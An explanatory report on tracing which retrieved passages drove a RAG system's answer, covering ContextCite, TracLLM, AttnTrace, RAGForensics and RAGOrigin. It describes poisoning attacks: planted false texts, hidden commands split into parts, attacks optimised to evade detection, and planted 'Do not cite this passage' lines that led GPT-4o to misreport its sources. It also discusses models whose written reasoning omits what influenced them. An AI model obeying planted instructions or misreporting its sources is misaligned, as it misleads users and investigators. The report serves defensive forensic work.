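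GraphRAG cited an average of 14.9 requirements per answer, and only about one in eight was in the reference answer. On 200 questions about Wikipedia passages, it cited 11.2 passages per answer, with a precision of 23%. Akarsu and Özdemir call over-citation "architecturally universal", but their counts show only that it persists across two collections and two embedding models for GraphRAG, one of the five pipelines. If the regulator's briefing had 15 citations per conclusion, retracting one report would cast doubt on many conclusions that never depended on it.

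GPT-5.4 rated 74% of GraphRAG's answers to one-link questions about the requirements as supported by the retrieved text, but only 40% of its answers to questions that needed three or more links. On the Wikipedia questions, that share rose with the number of links, from 42% to 58%. Akarsu and Özdemir suggest that links between requirements bring in contradictory material, while extra Wikipedia passages usually stay on topic. They did not test this explanation separately.

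The judges were a further source of uncertainty. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 rated the same 300 answers with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a different embedding model, kappa was 0.17. The change also reversed GPT-5.4's verdict in 41% of the 300 cases and GPT-4.1's in 26%. Akarsu and Özdemir treat these reversals as a sign of unstable judging, but they had rerun the pipelines, so the judges received different passages and probably different answers, and some verdicts should have changed. The weak agreement between the two judges on identical answers is better evidence that a support score depends on which judge assigns it.

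### Removing passages to see what changes

Reliance is a causal question, so an investigator can test it by experiment. If a passage led to a claim, removing the passage should make the claim less likely. The simplest version, called leave-one-out, gives passage i the score

score(i) = p(answer | all passages) − p(answer | all passages except i)

where p is the probability that the generator assigns to its original answer.

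This method fails when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose an inspection report and a laboratory report both list moisture as the cause of a failure. The table uses invented probabilities to compare this pair with the earlier Northgate pair, in which passage A describes a seal defect and passage B gives the transformer's model and year.

| Passages in the prompt | p, two reports with the same fact | p, Northgate pair |
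|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Inspection report only / passage A only | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Laboratory report only / passage B only | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Removing the inspection report lowers the probability by 0.01, and removing the laboratory report lowers it by 0.02. Leave-one-out therefore gives almost no credit to either, even though removing both would cut the probability to 0.05. The same problem affects conclusions based on counts. If moisture had caused ten more failures than any other fault, removing any one report would not change the conclusion that moisture was the most common cause, so no report would get credit.

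Testing each passage alone solves this problem, but it gives low scores to passages that support a conclusion only in combination. The two moisture reports would score 0.93 and 0.94, but passages A and B would score only 0.10 each, because the conclusion needs both.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles both cases. It averages what a passage adds over every order in which the passages could enter the prompt. The inspection report adds 0.88 if it enters first and 0.01 if it enters second, for an average of 0.445. The laboratory report averages 0.455. Passages A and B each add 0.05 or 0.80, depending on the order, so both average 0.425. An exact calculation requires testing every subset of the passages, and fifty passages have more than a million billion subsets, so practical methods test only a sample.

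### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the cost by fitting a simple model to a small number of random removals:

1. A program divides the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. It makes random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, the generator calculates the probability p of the statement under investigation. The generator doesn't write a new answer.
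4. The program fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences were present.

The linear model is

log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side converts a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. LASSO also needs few removals. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

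Attribution with 32 removals takes about 32 times as much computation as the original answer, although the calculations can run in parallel and the results can be reused for every statement in the answer. On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and text similarity at finding the sentences that mattered. When a context contained a hidden command, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

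The scores can also help check whether an answer is correct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the sentences that had most influenced its answer and prompted it to judge whether they supported that answer. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better this way than when it was given the whole context.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that the linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information, since the answer changes only when all of them are removed. With two copies, a random version omits both a quarter of the time, so the program can detect the effect. With ten copies, a random version omits all of them once in 1,024 times, so 32 versions have only about a 3% chance of including one that does. Nine inspection reports that repeat one inspector's diagnosis would pose nearly the same problem.

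A statement can also depend on an earlier sentence in the answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the birth year stays in the answer even when ContextCite removes the source it came from. In the regulator's briefing, recommendation C follows from conclusion A, so the analyst would have to trace A instead.

### Tracing a suspected attack

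Tran and colleagues treat traceback as a separate stage of defence, after retrieval, reranking and generation. It starts once someone knows that an answer is wrong, perhaps because a user complained. Traceback then ranks the passages by how much each contributed to the error, which is easier than deciding in advance whether any of them is malicious.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou et al., 2025) makes Shapley values practical to compute by searching in groups. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it divides them into eight groups of 25 and measures how much each group contributes to the answer. It keeps the five groups that contribute most, splits each in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. It does this with three scoring methods, including Shapley values, and keeps each passage's highest score.

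*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same team, uses attention weights instead. For each passage, AttnTrace averages the attention weights from the answer to the passage's five most-attended tokens, since the rest are mostly noise. Several planted passages with the same message would split the attention, because if m tokens match the answer equally well, none can get more than 1/m of the weight. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each with 40% of the passages, so that fewer planted passages split the attention each time.

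Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed RAGForensics for operators who use closed models, so it needs neither probabilities nor attention weights. It takes the question and the wrong answer, retrieves the top passages again, and asks a language model whether each one leads to that answer. It removes the ones that do and searches again until it has a full set of passages that the model considers harmless. This can uncover planted texts that ranked too low to reach the original prompt. RAGOrigin, a fourth method, also scores each text separately.

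The table gives results from the team that built AttnTrace and TracLLM. The main test used Natural Questions, with 50 retrieved passages and five texts planted by the PoisonedRAG attack. The last column reports a test in which the attacker split a hidden command into four parts and scattered them through a long document.

| Method | Needs | Planted texts found | Time per answer | Parts of a split command found |
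|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | Exact context, answer, model that gives probabilities | 89% | 144 seconds | Not tested |
| AttnTrace | Exact context, answer, model with readable attention weights | 96% | 8.5 seconds | 87% |
| RAGForensics | Question, wrong answer, document collection, any capable model | 99% | 170 seconds | 12% |
| RAGOrigin | Question, answer, candidate texts | 99% | 3.7 seconds | 37% |

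RAGOrigin is the best choice against ordinary false statements, since it was fast and accurate. RAGOrigin and RAGForensics did badly on the split command because no single part leads to the wrong answer. RAGForensics was also weak against hidden commands in general. In the same set of long documents, it found 42% of the passages that contained an unsplit command, compared with 81% each for RAGOrigin and AttnTrace.

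The split-command test was somewhat artificial. GPT-4o mini, the target model, mostly did not follow the command when it also had a user's question to answer, so the researchers removed the question. A test with two false documents designed to work together is closer to the regulator's situation. One document attributed the true claim to Wikipedia and the false claim to an entertainment magazine, and the other contained an instruction to believe the magazine. AttnTrace found 99% of these documents and TracLLM found 91%.

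Wang and colleagues also attacked AttnTrace. They used full access to the model's internals to optimise planted texts that would produce the false answer while attracting little attention. AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first in every successful attack. Adapted attacks did better against Choudhary and colleagues' attention filter, but tracing is easier than filtering. A planted passage could evade the filter by keeping attention fairly even, but to evade AttnTrace it had to attract less attention than a genuine passage while still determining the answer. The AttnTrace test covered only 50 questions, with one planted text among ten genuine ones.

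The main argument that TracLLM can withstand adaptive attackers is a proof by Wang and colleagues. They show that TracLLM will find all the planted texts if it returns at least as many passages as the attacker planted and the wrong answer appears either exactly when all the planted texts are present or exactly when at least one is. Real answers may not follow either rule exactly, because genuine passages also affect them. Zhang and colleagues report that RAGForensics withstood two attacks designed to evade it.

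None of these methods can establish that a passage is false. TracLLM and AttnTrace return as many passages as the investigator asks for, even if nobody planted anything. The genuine record of Northgate's seal replacement could also get a high score, so someone still has to check with the engineers.

### What the record has to contain

Most of these methods need the exact context of the original run, including the instructions and the order of the passages, so a log with only answers and citations is not enough. RAGForensics can work without a saved prompt because it searches the collection again, but it will miss a forged report that someone has since deleted. It will also miss a passage that someone altered after retrieval, because the index still holds the genuine text.

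The model is harder to preserve than the prompt. ContextCite needs the probability the model assigns to a fixed piece of text, and AttnTrace needs the model's attention weights. Companies that host closed models do not provide these weights, and they may change or retire the model before anyone questions the answer.

A substitute model can work for tracing attacks. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to trace answers from GPT-5. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 4%, the same as with no attack. Planted texts probably suit this approach because attackers write them to influence any model. When no text is planted, GPT-5 and Llama might rely on different reports, so a trace from a substitute is weaker evidence of what led to the conclusion. TracLLM can also use a closed model directly, by comparing the wording of its new answers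 with the original, but this requires the same model to be available.

The regulator could avoid the problem by running the attribution on the day it writes the briefing and saving the scores. At Korn's estimated cost for a single-pass pipeline, 32 removals per question would add about $13 per 1,000 questions. The attribution would require a model that provides probabilities, such as an open one the regulator runs itself.

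A briefing written in stages needs a separate attribution for each model call. In the forty-report example, the call that wrote conclusion A received only the eight notes, so removing passages from its prompt can trace the conclusion to note 4 but no further. Note 4 can be traced to report 17 only if the software also saved the prompt that produced the note.

### Whether written reasoning is enough

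Reasoning models often mention the passages they use in their written steps, which might make separate attribution unnecessary if those steps reflect what influences the model. There is some evidence that they do. In the AdversarialCoT experiment, planted documents misled the target model more after the attacker revised them to rebut objections in its reasoning. This strategy should have worked less well if the reasoning were unrelated to the answer, although the revised documents may simply have been more persuasive.

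But a model can write plausible reasoning that leaves out a passage that influenced it. Wallat and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues found that models depended heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks but produced it after the fact for others. Current reasoning models may depend on it more, because developers train them to reason before answering. But even reasoning that affects the answer can leave out other things that affected it.

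An attacker can also influence how a model describes its sources. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a context with planted false statements, along with the resulting answer, and asked it to list the passages that led to the answer. On Natural Questions, 88% of the passages it listed were planted, almost the same as for TracLLM. When they added "Do not cite this passage" to each planted text, the figure fell to 50%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the test covered lists of sources rather than full reasoning. Planted instructions could still work on written reasoning, since the model reads them before writing either.

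Written reasoning is more useful as a lead for the investigator to test. If it names report 17, the investigator can remove that report from the saved prompt and run the model again several times. If the conclusion does not change, the model may have relied on something else, or another report may contain the same fact. Removing every report with that fact would help show which.
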